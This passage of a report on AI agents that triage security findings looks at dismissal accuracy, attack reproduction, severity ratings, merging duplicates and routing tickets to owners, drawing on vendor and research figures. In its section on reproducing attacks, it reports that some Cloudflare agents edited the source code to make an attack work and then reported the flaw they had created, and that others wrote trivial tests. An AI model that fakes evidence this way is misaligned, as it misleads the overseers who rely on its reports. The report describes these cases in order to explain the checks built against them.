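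Elastic doesn't report how often the agent's rejections are correct, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It says the agent rejects about 70% of reports at the analysis stage. If the same was true of the sample, the agent accepted 90 of the 300 reports, of which about 61 were valid and 29 were not. An accuracy of 84% means 48 errors in total, so the other 19 errors were valid reports that the agent rejected. That is 9% of its 210 rejections and nearly a quarter of the 80 valid reports. If the agent accepted 60 or 120 reports, the share of wrong rejections would be about 12% or 5%, respectively. Even 5% is far above the limit of one error in 356 calculated from the invented costs for a dismissal.

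Elastic then ran the agent on all 3,317 reports in its history and found problems that the sample had not shown. The agent accepted too many invalid reports of injection flaws and rejected too many valid reports of cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. Access control remained the hardest category. A sample of 300 is too small to reveal such differences. If one report in ten concerned XSS and a quarter of those were valid, the sample would contain only seven or eight valid XSS reports.

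The 85% may also overstate the agent's accuracy. Elastic tuned the rules on its full report history and doesn't say that it kept the 764 reports separate. It says accuracy on new reports is what counts, but it had used the system on them for only several weeks when it published these results. On the other hand, the engineers may have been wrong in some of the disagreements.

Elastic argues that because a person reviews every report, the agent's accuracy "affects efficiency, not safety". That holds only if the engineer would notice a wrong rejection. People tend to accept automated recommendations, and an engineer who gets a complete analysis recommending rejection has little reason to repeat the work.

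### Semgrep hides findings instead of closing them

Semgrep's agent, originally called Assistant, has more authority than Elastic's. It reads a scanner finding with the surrounding code, the data's path through that code and earlier decisions about the same rule, then labels the finding probably real or probably false. Semgrep's *How we built an AppSec AI that security researchers agree with* (2025) explains that the agent decides whether a finding interrupts a developer. Findings it judges false stay in a backlog, where security engineers can review them. Semgrep's *Announcing an AI AppSec engineer that users agree with* says the filter "will never close a finding for you".

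A hidden finding is easier to recover than a closed one, but somebody has to look at it, and Semgrep doubts that many teams will. It calculates that triaging 100,000 findings at 15 minutes each would take three people working around the clock for a year. That workload is a good argument for automating triage, but it also means that a wrongly hidden finding could go unnoticed as long as a wrongly closed one.

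Semgrep's first evidence of its agent's accuracy came from users, who agreed with the agent over 90% of the time. The company didn't trust that number because users had to type a command to give feedback, and those who got a bad answer might have moved on without reporting it. Semgrep therefore had its security researchers judge more than 2,000 findings, and the agent agreed with them only about 55% of the time.

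Most of the disagreement was about false alarms. The agent agreed with the researchers on over 91% of the findings they considered real, but on only 25% of those they considered false. Semgrep raised these figures to 96% and 41% by trying other models and giving the agent more context, such as how reliable each scanner rule is. Improving one figure tended to lower the other, and Semgrep chose to prioritize agreement on real findings.

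The headline figure of 96% covers only the real findings, and Semgrep gives no overall figure for the improved agent. Semgrep's first results imply that about 45% of the test findings were real, in which case overall agreement rose from 55% to about 66%.

### Two meanings of "96%"

A January 2025 article reported that the agent kept 96% of real findings, which is its recall. Semgrep's metrics page also gives a figure of 96%, but for the "false positive confidence rate", defined as how often the agent is correct when it calls a finding false. This figure measures the precision of the agent's dismissals, yet a footnote on the page refers readers to the January article for an explanation of the numbers.

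The difference matters because precision depends on the base rate. Suppose a customer has 1,000 findings, and the agent keeps 96% of the real ones and hides 41% of the false ones, as in January 2025.

| | 300 are real | 700 are real |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings hidden | 12 | 28 |
| False findings hidden | 287 | 123 |
| All hidden findings | 299 | 151 |
| Share of hidden findings that are false | 96% | 81% |

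When 30% of findings are real, the agent keeps 96% of the real ones and, by coincidence, 96% of the findings it hides are false alarms. When 70% are real, the same agent still keeps 96% of the real ones, but almost one in five of the findings it hides is real. A customer whose scanner rarely raises false alarms would therefore be wrong to take the January figure as the share of hidden findings that are false alarms.

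The precision of an agent's dismissals doesn't determine its recall of real flaws. If an agent hides 600 of 1,000 findings and 96% of those dismissals are correct, it hides 24 real flaws. That is 8% of the real flaws if the 1,000 findings include 300, but 24% if they include 100.

Li and Jayaram (2025), in *Our AI Assistant is handling 60% of incoming triage work for customers*, also report 96%, but here it is the share of the agent's decisions that customers confirmed on review. They stress that the figure doesn't come from an internal benchmark. By then the agent acted only on findings it judged false, so the figure mostly concerns dismissals. It still depends on which decisions customers chose to review and how carefully they reviewed them.

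Semgrep has published little since then. It launched a broader product called Multimodal in March 2026, according to its *Attackers Can't Have All the Advantage* (2026). Semgrep's metrics page now uses the new name, but its results are still dated August 21, 2025. They cover more than 6.5 million findings, of which the agent filtered out an average of 60%. Semgrep's product page lists agreement rates of 96% for security researchers and 95% for users.

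The 60% is a large increase from the one in five given in the filter's announcement. Li and Jayaram explain that Semgrep keeps accuracy at 95% or more and lets the number of hidden findings vary, so a better model hides more findings without raising accuracy. This is a sensible way to use a threshold, but the number of mistakes grows as the filter hides more findings. At 96% precision, hiding 200 of 1,000 findings conceals eight real flaws, and hiding 600 conceals 24.

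### Independent tests of dismissals

Researchers outside these companies have tested agents on findings whose true status they knew or could estimate. The agents dismissed many false alarms, but they usually dismissed a substantial share of real flaws too.

Xiong and Zhang ran their best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent framework, on a public set of 2,740 small Java programs. At least one of four scanners had raised a false alarm on 98.3% of the harmless programs, and the agent reduced this to 6.3%. But it also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws (22%) in the vulnerable programs.

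The error rate varied widely by type of flaw. The agent wrongly dismissed 0.4% of XSS flaws, 1.1% of SQL injection flaws and 2.4% of command injection flaws, but 77% of weak encryption flaws and 85% of weak hashing flaws. An agent can recognize an injection flaw by following data through the code. Judging whether an encryption method is too weak requires knowing the method and what it protects, and the agent often treated warnings about cryptography as advice on good practice. A team could reasonably consider letting such an agent dismiss injection findings after testing it on the team's own code, while people continue to decide the cryptographic ones.

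The choice of model also changes the balance between the two kinds of error. On 50 alerts from real Java projects, GPT-5 in the OpenHands framework identified 93% of the false alarms, but 30% of its dismissals were real flaws. DeepSeek Chat in the same framework dismissed no real flaws but identified only 39% of the false alarms.

In *SASTBENCH*, Feiglin and Dar (2026) built a harder test with a more typical base rate. It has 299 publicly listed vulnerabilities among 2,737 samples, and the rest are scanner findings that they assumed to be false. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 Coder and Llama 4 Maverick. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The best result was 0.148, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt written by a security specialist.

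This result needs some caution because a few of the supposedly false findings may be real. The real and false samples also came from different sources, so a model might be able to tell them apart without judging the flaw itself. To check for this, Feiglin and Dar trained simple classifiers that couldn't explore the code. These had limited success, and Feiglin and Dar concluded that such clues were not a serious problem. But the best classifier scored 0.26 on the quarter of the data held back for testing, well above any agent. The samples therefore seem to differ in ways that have little to do with whether a flaw is real, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how well a trained filter would work in practice.

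More recent models do better on a related task. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 75 cases in which a project uses a third-party library with a known flaw. Scanners usually flag such cases by matching the library's name and version, without checking whether the project uses the faulty part. Security specialists judged that the flaw actually affected the project in 22 cases. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 89.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 88.4%. The other models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7 and two versions of DeepSeek V4.

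Opus is still the better choice for dismissing findings because it recognized 88% of the affected projects, while GPT-5.5 recognized 73%. GPT-5.5 had higher overall accuracy because it raised fewer false alarms, but those are the less serious mistake. With only 22 affected projects, the gap in recognition rates could partly be luck.

When the models judged a project safe, they also had to give a reason, such as that the faulty code never runs or that a setting blocks the attack. GPT-5.5 got both the verdict and the reason right in 78% of cases, 11 percentage points below its accuracy on the verdict alone. A correct dismissal with the wrong reason can cause trouble later, because someone who doesn't know that a setting protects the project may change it.

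### Proving that an error can't happen

Dismissing a finding takes stronger evidence than accepting it, because an agent can show that a flaw is real with one input that triggers it, but must rule out every such input to show that a finding is false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a flaw in an Android driver that an AI filter and human reviewers had all missed. The code rejects any value above 16 before using it to control a loop that writes to a list of 16 items, which looks safe. But the program then shortens the value from 64 bits to 32, so a large negative number can pass the check and become 17, and the loop can write past the end of the list.

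Li and colleagues compared two ways of dismissing warnings on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. In one, a language model investigated each warning and decided whether to dismiss it. In the other, called EVIDENT, the model only wrote a small program that isolated the relevant code. A conventional analyzer then examined that program for all possible values, and the system dismissed the warning only if the analyzer could rule the error out. Because the model might accidentally exclude the dangerous values when writing the program, EVIDENT required it to leave numerical inputs unrestricted and checked that it did.

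| Method, all with GPT-5.5 | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, a general coding agent | 124 | 18 | 73% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76% |
| BugLens, an AI warning filter | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71% |

EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy in the table, but it is the only method that would be suitable for dismissing warnings without review. It also dismissed no bugs when run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.1 or GPT-5.4 mini, although the weaker models left more warnings unresolved. Codex dismissed fewer bugs when told to be careful, but still dismissed more than a quarter of them.

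The method wrongly dismissed none of the 40 real bugs, which is encouraging, but the true rate of wrong dismissals could still be as high as about 7%. Li and colleagues also developed their checks on the same 200 warnings they used for the test, though with a different model. The method currently covers only memory and integer errors in C code, so it can't determine whether a web application gives a user too much access. A team could use it to dismiss the warnings it can rule out and have people review the rest.

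Technical failures should never count as dismissals. In *QASecClaw* (2026), if the model times out or returns an answer the software can't read, the system keeps the whole batch of findings. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) warns that an error message from a model provider can arrive as ordinary text, so a failed run looks like a completed one that found nothing.

### Assurances that models don't check

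An agent that dismisses a finding usually relies on a reassuring fact, such as that the program checks a value before using it. The agent may not verify that fact if it came from another tool. *Trusting the Tool* gave language models notes from a code analyzer and asked whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable. Some notes were true, some falsely claimed that the code was safe, and others falsely claimed that it wasn't. It covered eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

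False assurances did much more harm than false alarms. The share of real flaws that models found was up to 19 percentage points lower with false assurances than with true notes about the same code, and it dropped most for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. Not every model followed this pattern. For example, Kimi K2.6 flagged nearly every function regardless of what was in the notes.

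The models could often have detected the false assurances. In its ordinary answers, DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so the main problem with its ordinary answers was evidently that it didn't check the assurances.

Asking the model to be more careful did not reliably help. One rewording of the notes raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points at first, but on new functions the gain fell to 8 points, which was not statistically significant. A separate model call worked better. It checked each claim and showed the auditing model which ones the code contradicted. On unseen functions in *Trusting the Tool*, this raised DeepSeek's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. An Alibaba model gained only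 six points, which could be chance.

These were single functions without the rest of the program, but real triage agents rely on assurances too. Semgrep's agent stores customers' knowledge as "memories", such as Li and Jayaram's example that data counts as safe once a particular function has checked it. Customers approve each memory, which applies only to specific rules, types of flaw and projects. But if a developer later weakens that function, the memory becomes false, and the agent may hide every finding that depends on it. A team can reduce this risk by making a memory expire when the code it describes changes.

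### Reproducing the attack

A working attack is a much better reason to accept a finding without review than a high confidence score. Among findings with a well-calibrated score of 0.95, about five in 100 are false, and the score can't be used to tell which ones. A working attack is evidence about the particular finding, and anyone can rerun it. Developers can also use it to test the fix.

However, the attack has to be genuine. Cloudflare runs agents that search its own code for flaws, and some have edited the source code to make their attack work, then reported the flaw they had created. Others wrote tests that showed only that a command designed to run programs does so. Cloudflare now requires the agent to state who the attacker is and which security boundary the attack crosses. The test must run on the original code, ordinary software verifies that the cited files exist, and a separate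 agent tries to disprove the finding.

Even a genuine attack doesn't prove that the flaw matters in production. At Cloudflare, about 12,057 of 20,799 candidate findings passed validation and were combined with findings from a second search system. Removing duplicates left about 8,400, and Cloudflare set aside 1,154 of them, about one in seven, because they named the wrong code repository or posed little risk. Some of those may have come from the second system, which may have had different rules. Errors of this kind are wrong acceptances, so they are fairly minor. A team could therefore let an agent accept findings without review when the attack works on unmodified code and crosses a boundary that the team cares about.

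A failed attack is much weaker evidence. At Elastic, reproduction confirms about half of the reports it is tried on. Many of the others fail because the researcher tested an old version, or because the product is doing what the researcher configured it to do. Both are good reasons to reject a report, but the agent has to establish that one of them applies. The agent may also have built the attack badly, as Czarniak concedes in Mandiant's guide, or lacked the right environment. Cloudflare's agents can request missing tools, and they did so 25,472 times across 128 code repositories. One asked for a machine running FreeBSD to confirm an attack.

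Suppose an agent tries to reproduce 100 findings, half of them real. It reproduces 70% of the real flaws and none of the false ones. All 35 findings it reproduces are therefore real, but so are 15 of the 65 it fails to reproduce, or 23%. To lower that share to the one in 356 allowed earlier for dismissals, the agent would have to reproduce 99.7% of the real flaws.

Cloudflare treats a finding without a working attack as fake, though it has a category for plausible findings that a person needs to reproduce. This strict rule makes more sense for Cloudflare than it would for a bug bounty program, because Cloudflare's agents scan the same code repeatedly and a later run may rediscover a flaw that an earlier one discarded. An outside researcher may report a flaw only once. Cloudflare doesn't claim to know how many real flaws its system misses.

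A team can make a failed attack more informative by also running it on a version that has the flaw. If the attack works on the flawed version and fails on the current one, the agent probably built it correctly and the current version is probably safe. If it fails on both, the team has learned little and should keep the finding open.

### Severity ratings

Severity ratings tend to be too high. *Narratives Mislead* found this in bug bounty reports. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) found the same for 384 published vulnerabilities. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, the questions that determine how urgently an organization should act. All four overstated the urgency more often than they understated it.

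Agents sometimes accept a finding without review because they rely on the researcher's own description. Elastic found that early versions of its agent adopted the report's language without checking it in over 30% of analyses, so its second agent calculates its own score before it sees the first one. Elastic says analysts also commonly get scores wrong, either by assuming that an attacker needs fewer privileges than the attack requires or by scoring the worst theoretical damage instead of the realistic damage.

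Newer systems can fill in missing scores fairly well. In *Agentic VM*, Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict the eight attributes that make up a basic CVSS score, and they report 89.3% accuracy. If that is the accuracy for each attribute and the errors are independent, the model would get all eight right only about 40% of the time, although one wrong attribute may change the score only slightly. The system can send low-confidence predictions to a person.

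Developers who respond urgently to a finding with an overstated severity waste effort, but they will usually notice the error. Understating the severity can have the same effect as dismissing the finding. Arifin and colleagues set their system to leave out vulnerabilities that score below 7.0, which helped it reduce one set of 3,983 findings to 82. A serious flaw mistakenly scored 6.9 would be left out even though nobody had judged it false. A team that uses such a cutoff should recheck a sample of the findings below it, as it would with dismissals.

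## Merging duplicates and assigning owners without review

After accepting a finding as real, a team has to check whether it duplicates an earlier one and decide who should fix it. An agent can make both decisions without review, but a wrong merge is much harder to notice than a wrong owner.

### How software recognizes a duplicate

Duplicates are easiest to merge when they share an identifier. If two scanners report the same entry from the public CVE catalog on the same server, an ordinary program can merge the findings. But flaws in a company's own code rarely have a CVE number, and scanners often give the same flaw different names and severities.

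A program can also detect duplicates by comparing code locations. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that took fourth place in a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, for software that finds and repairs flaws by itself. The system proves each flaw with an input that crashes the program being tested. If two inputs cause crashes at the same file and line, the system treats them as duplicates. If the lines differ, three language models read both crash reports, and the system treats the inputs as duplicates if at least two models do.

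Both parts of this rule can fail. Two different flaws may crash a program at the same line if both pass bad data to a shared function, such as one that copies memory. The vote works well only if the models make different mistakes. If each model wrongly matched 10% of distinct pairs and their errors were unrelated, at least two of the three would agree on a wrong match 2.8% of the time. If all three made the same mistakes, the rate would stay at 10%. Models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions, so the rate would probably fall between those two figures.

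The contest also rewarded merging duplicates more than a company should. Duplicate submissions lowered a team's score, so Sheng and colleagues had good reason to remove them. They were more careful about discarding repairs, because several different repairs could be valid attempts at the same flaw. The system discarded a repair only if it differed from an earlier one by fewer than ten single-character edits, if it arrived within three seconds of another repair for the same crash, or if the flaw already had five repairs.

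Comparing text can match duplicate reports despite differences that hand-written rules would miss. *GPTrace* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to turn each crash report into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then groups crashes with similar embeddings. However, similar wording doesn't prove that two reports describe the same flaw. Two reports of SQL injection on different pages of a website may differ by only a few words, and each page may need its own fix.

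Similarity is therefore better for finding possible duplicates than for confirming them. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) split the work this way in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They had 24 combinations of model and software search the same code for flaws, twice each. A fixed program picked out possible matches, and a language model helped decide which findings had the same root cause. The 48 runs produced about 3,350 confirmed security findings, but only 265 different flaws. Few companies would scan the same code 48 times, so their share of duplicates will usually be lower.

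A team also has to define what counts as the same flaw. If five pages call one function that lacks a security check, a scanner may report five flaws that a developer can fix with one change. But the reports may look just as similar when each page lacks its own check and needs a separate fix. A team can test whether two findings are duplicates by asking if a single code change would fix both, because it will assume both are fixed when it closes the merged ticket.

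### The cost of a wrong merge

Suppose an agent makes 4,000 merges in a year and 98% of them are right. Each of the other 80 puts a finding into the ticket for a different flaw, and a developer may close that ticket after fixing only one of the two. If half of those 80 findings are false alarms, the team could still lose track of 40 real flaws.

Whether 98% accuracy is acceptable depends mostly on what the team does before closing a ticket. Suppose the spare ticket from a missed duplicate takes a developer 20 minutes, or $30 at $90 an hour. The 3,920 correct merges then save about $118,000. If a wrong merge costs $5,000, the invented figure used earlier, the 80 wrong ones cost $400,000, and merging would save money only if at least 99.4% of merges were right. If the team reruns the attack from every original finding before closing a ticket, a wrong merge costs only about $300. The 80 mistakes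 then cost $24,000, well below the $118,000 saved, so 98% is good enough.

Vendors haven't shown that their products reach either level. Brinqa, which sells software for managing security findings, has an agent that merges duplicate findings as they arrive. Hibbert writes in *AI Deduplication Agent* that the agent compares descriptions, affected systems and severity instead of relying on CVE numbers. Hibbert calls the agent's decisions accurate but gives no error rate.

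HackerOne's AI groups similar reports and explains why they match, and a person approves or overrides the result. Pearson and Russchen report in *56% Faster Validation* that teams accept 94% of its recommendations. That figure also covers recommendations about eligibility and priority, and a reviewer can accept a wrong merge, so it doesn't show how many merges are correct.

### Merges that build on earlier merges

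Errors add up when an agent keeps adding findings to the same record. Joining four findings takes three merges. If each merge is right 98% of the time and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are right is 0.98³, or about 94%. For ten findings, which take nine merges, it is about 83%.

A chain of merges can also join findings that an agent would never have merged directly. Suppose one report describes a missing permission check on the invoice download page, and a vaguer one describes missing checks on "the billing pages". The agent merges them, then adds a third report about the refund page because it matches "the billing pages" well enough. A developer then fixes only the invoice page and closes the ticket, leaving the refund flaw unfixed.

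The agent can avoid this by comparing each new finding with every finding in the record, or at least with the first. Sheng and colleagues use the first proof of each flaw as the reference when they group proofs with repairs and outside reports. In the billing example, the refund report wouldn't match the invoice report and would get its own ticket.

According to Hibbert, Brinqa's agent keeps the original records and shows users which findings it merged and why. A team can undo a merge, but only if somebody notices the mistake. Once the ticket has closed, the most likely warning is a new report of the unfixed flaw. But an agent that merged the flaw into that record once will probably do so again and treat the new report as already resolved. When the agent matches a report to a closed record, it should reopen the record or send the match to a person.

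A flaw's disappearance from later scans is also weak evidence that somebody fixed it, at least when an AI does the scanning. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had language models scan the same JavaScript code five times with the same instructions. Of the 161 flaws that the models reported and Snyk's conventional scanner had not, 80 appeared in only one scan and 22 appeared in all five. Claude was much more consistent on flaws that the conventional scanner also reported, finding 134 of 158 every time. Snyk sells that scanner and recommends using both kinds. Even so, a team that closes a merged record because an AI scan came back clean may be mistaking random variation for a fix.

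### HackerOne's routing system

Haagsma's *How We Reached 91% Automated Routing Accuracy in Exposure Management* gives an unusually detailed account of how HackerOne uses an agent to assign owners, without review, to reports about its own products. Before that, an engineer read every report, decided which of at least 47 product areas it concerned, and looked up the labels that would send it to the right team in GitLab, where developers track their work. Different engineers might send similar flaws to different teams.

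HackerOne's AI system, Hai, now reads each report's title and description and compares them with a "routing map" of product areas and the teams that own them. It returns an area, a team, the GitLab labels and a confidence score from 0 to 100. At 90 or above, the software fills in the fields, checks that the labels are set correctly and opens a ticket for the team. Below 90, it records the prediction and leaves the decision to a person. A separate program posts the status of every report to a Slack channel, including whether anyone has claimed it, so unclaimed reports stay visible.

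HackerOne chose the cut-off by comparing Hai's predictions with reports that people had reviewed. Over "100+ reports", Hai was 91% accurate at the cut-off and covered about 64% of them. At those rates, Hai sends about 58 of every 100 reports to the right team and 6 to the wrong one, and leaves 36 for people.

This is a small test. If HackerOne checked 64 routed reports, the 95% confidence interval for Hai's accuracy runs from roughly 81% to 96%. The measured accuracy may also be slightly too high if HackerOne used the same reports to choose the cut-off. Even so, 81% would exceed the 79% required for an owner assignment under the invented costs used earlier.

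Hai's decisions scoring 90 or more were right 91% of the time, but this doesn't show that its scores are calibrated, because 90 is the lowest score in that group, not the average. The one prediction that Haagsma follows from start to finish scored 95. If most scores were around 95, a calibrated system would have been right about 95% of the time, so Hai would be slightly overconfident. The 91% also doesn't show whether a score of 99 is safer than a score of 91, or how often Hai was right below the cut-off. If it was also right 91% of the time below the cut-off, sending those 36 reports in 100 to people has no benefit.

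### What "high confidence" means in different products

Several products let customers divide an agent's suggestions into confidence bands and treat each band differently. Brinqa's *Attribution Agent* fills in missing fields such as the "remediation owner", the person or team that should fix a finding. It learns from data about the affected systems, existing ownership data and records of who fixed similar findings. If its confidence score is above 0.75, it fills in the owner, and other software can open a ticket immediately. Between 0.50 and 0.75, it marks the owner as a suggestion that a person has to accept, and below 0.50 it leaves the field blank. Customers can change these limits for each field.

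Datadog's *Ownership Agent* does similar work for cloud systems. ServiceNow's *Business App Mapping AI Agent confidence thresholds* covers an agent that links business applications to the services they use. The two agents have very different default limits.

| Agent | Acts without review | Leaves it to a person | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, product team | 0.90 and above | Below 0.90 | – |
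| Datadog, team responsible for a finding | 0.85 and above | Below 0.85 | – |
| Brinqa, remediation owner | 0.75 and above | 0.50 to 0.75 | Below 0.50 |
| ServiceNow, link from application to service | 0.30 and above | 0.10 to 0.29 | Below 0.10 |

ServiceNow calls a score of 0.30 "high", while Brinqa's agent would discard a suggestion with that score. The two agents do different tasks and may use different scales, so the comparison doesn't show that ServiceNow's standard is too lax. But customers can't learn much from a "high" label until they check how often suggestions in that band are right in their own company.

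Brinqa's documentation sensibly recommends ranking sources for ownership, with manual entries first, the company's inventory second and the agent last. The agent then supplies an owner only when the other two sources don't have one. A wrong suggestion can still create a ticket, but it can't replace an owner that somebody entered by hand.

Public descriptions of Brinqa's agent differ on how much a person has to approve. Help Net Security's *Brinqa targets manual bottlenecks in exposure management with integrated AI agents* says the agents keep people in control of final decisions. SecurityBrief US says a person approves changes before they take effect. But under the default settings in Brinqa's documentation, suggestions scoring above 0.75 take effect without approval. The product may have changed since its launch, or the articles may describe only the middle band of scores. Customers who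 want to approve every assignment should check the settings.

Most claims about the benefits come only from vendors. Brinqa's *Agentic Exposure Management That Shortens the Exposure Window* says ownership gaps "often exceed 60–80%" in complex companies. The paper attributes this figure to Brinqa's customer data but doesn't explain how Brinqa measured a gap. Brinqa's software shows customers an accuracy figure for each field the agent predicts. If the agent calculates accuracy from existing records, the figure measures how well its predictions match those records, including any that are out of date.

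### Automatic assignment at Ericsson

The best evidence on automatic assignment comes from the telecommunications company Ericsson. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) studies TRR, a tool that has assigned bug reports at Ericsson without human approval since April 2019. The results may not carry over directly to language models and security findings, because TRR is a simple statistical model based on word counts and other features, and the reports cover all kinds of faults in mobile network products. TRR's two main developers co-wrote the study, but Ericsson built the tool for its own use and the study includes plenty of criticism.

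Ericsson first wanted TRR to assign every report to one of more than 20 modules, each the responsibility of several teams. In 2018 it picked the right module only about half the time, while people were right 75% to 78% of the time. A manager said the project would end if TRR didn't reach 70% by November, and when it missed the target Ericsson put the project on hold. The developers then let TRR assign only the reports it was most confident about. It has since assigned about 30% of reports with an accuracy of about 75%, roughly the same as people. The study gives figures of around 50% and about 62.5% for its accuracy over all predictions, including those it doesn't act on. The confidence threshold clearly selects the more accurate predictions, but it leaves about 70% of reports to people.

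Reports that TRR assigned were also resolved faster, and Borg and colleagues estimate that automatic assignment cut the time from report to finished repair by 21%. They adjusted for TRR's confidence because TRR handles the clearer reports, which might be quicker to fix anyway. The estimate still depends on their assumptions about what else affects repair time. An obvious reason for the gain is that TRR didn't have to wait for the morning meeting where coordinators in Sweden assigned reports. TRR once assigned a report from North America at 4 a.m. Swedish time, and a team in Asia picked it up within the hour instead of on its next working day.

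Assigning a report automatically saves much less time than a misrouted report wastes. Three senior engineers used to spend about two minutes each on every report, so 100 automatic assignments save about ten hours of work. One manager estimated that every misrouted report wastes 5 to 10 hours, which costs much more than the $60 per misrouted ticket in the earlier invented example. If TRR misrouted one or two more reports in every hundred than people do, that would cancel the saving. TRR is worth using at 75% accuracy because Ericsson's coordinators are wrong about as often.

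Mistakes are less of a problem at other companies. Borg and colleagues compare Ericsson with İşbank, a large Turkish bank where a tool assigns every incoming issue, about 380 a day. About 15% go to the wrong team, yet researchers there found no objections to the tool. Borg and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Ericsson's size and the complexity of its products.

Within Ericsson too, wrong assignments create more work for some teams than others, so modules can have different confidence thresholds. Many of the managers wanted TRR's confidence to be 98% or 99% before it sent them a report. One accepted 50% because her module sits near the top of the system and would receive most unclear reports anyway, so a wrong assignment added little work for her team. A security team could likewise set a low threshold for a team that already handles unclaimed findings.

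### Tickets that stay with the wrong team

Managers of a lower-level module at Ericsson complained that misrouted reports tend to stay with the first module that receives them, because it is hard to persuade another module to take one. A manager elsewhere in the company said that when a person sends a report to the wrong place, the recipient can talk to them, but "you just cannot fight a machine". TRR also sometimes bypassed higher-level teams that would have investigated first, so reports arrived without the information needed to start work.

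Mistakes also came in groups. When a new kind of fault appeared, TRR might receive five similar reports in a week and send them all to the same wrong team. A few such weeks can destroy a team's trust in a tool that is right most of the time, and for a while the radio module's team asked the developers to stop assigning reports to it automatically.

These problems also affect the accuracy figure. Borg and colleagues count an assignment as right if the report is resolved in the first module that receives it. A wrong assignment therefore counts as right if a team gives up on passing the report along and fixes the fault itself. A sensible assignment can also count as wrong, such as sending a possible test simulator fault first to the product team, which has to rule out a fault in the product before the simulator team starts work.

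About 81% of reports were reassigned at most twice, but 7% were reassigned five times or more. Five reassignments of a security flaw could leave systems exposed for weeks. A team can limit this by having a person decide the owner after a report has been returned twice, and by naming someone recipients can contact about a wrong assignment.

Of the three coordinators Borg and colleagues interviewed, one wrongly thought TRR only made recommendations and another wasn't sure. Borg and colleagues interpret this partly as a sign that the tool fits in smoothly, but they also recommend training. Such confusion would be more worrying for security findings, because a coordinator who believes a colleague chose every owner has no reason to look for the software's mistakes.

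Newer language models have not obviously solved the problem. *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to choose developers for bug reports. On reports from Mozilla, the right developer was often among the model's first ten suggestions but much less often first. Choosing one developer is harder than choosing a team, and larger models may do better. Such a shortlist saves a person time, but it isn't accurate enough to assign bugs without review.

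*TianoForge* (2026), a system for a firmware project, has a language model choose a developer from a fixed list. If the model names someone who isn't on the list, the software assigns the bug to the first developer on it. That developer gets all the bugs the model failed to assign, and their tickets look like any others. Sending these bugs to a person for review would be safer.

### Keeping up with who owns what

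An agent also needs up-to-date ownership records. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes Ownesty, a system at Facebook, now Meta, that suggests owners for millions of files, database tables and other assets. It uses logs of who has worked on each one, and people can accept or reject its suggestions. Facebook recorded about 10,000 changes of owner in four months among roughly 100,000 scheduled data jobs. The company was cleaning up its records at the time, so the usual rate is probably lower, but an unmaintained list would still become unreliable quickly. The paper gives no accuracy figures for Ownesty's suggestions.

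A confidence score may not reveal this problem. HackerOne's agent, for example, scores how well a report matches a product area and then looks up the team. If that area moved to another team and nobody updated the map, the agent could assign every report about it to the old team with a confidence of 95. Similarly, TRR made wrong predictions at Ericsson because the list it relied on was missing new organizational codes. Its developers eventually noticed the pattern and corrected the list.

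Some vendors look up owners when a finding arrives instead of relying on a stored list. Tenable's *Vulnerability remediation* (2026) describes an agent that checks the company's login system to see who administers an affected system, who belongs to the group responsible for it and who has used it recently. The agent then opens a ticket, with human approval wherever the customer requires it. This should avoid assigning findings to people who have left or changed teams, provided that the login system is current. But a recent user may not be responsible for the affected system. Tenable publishes no figures on how often its agent finds the right person.

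*Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers work for Sola Security, which built the system they tested. Its agents search tickets, code history, activity logs and staff directories for people connected with a cloud resource, such as a database or server. The researchers tested the system on 100 resources in a company that didn't use the standard tags for recording owners. For comparison, they gave Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, access to the company's live systems but no information about how the company worked.

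| People with a verified connection to a resource | Total | Sola's system found | Claude Code found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named on the resource or recorded as its creator | 49 | 47 | 48 |
| Build, change or run it, but not named on it | 141 | 131 | 53 |
| Weaker connection | 40 | 20 | 29 |

Claude Code did as well as the specialized system at finding owners who were named on the resource, but it missed most of the people who did the work without being named. A simple agent may therefore be good enough for a company with well-kept records, but less useful for one with poor records, which needs the help more. The total includes only people whom at least one of the two systems found, so both probably missed others.

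Few suggestions were wrong. The evaluation rejected 12 people suggested by Sola's system and 10 suggested by Claude Code. Eight in each group had left the company or didn't appear in its directories. An ordinary program could prevent these mistakes by checking every name against the staff directory before opening a ticket. According to Datadog's *Set Up Ownership Preferences*, customers can also list owners that its agent must never suggest.

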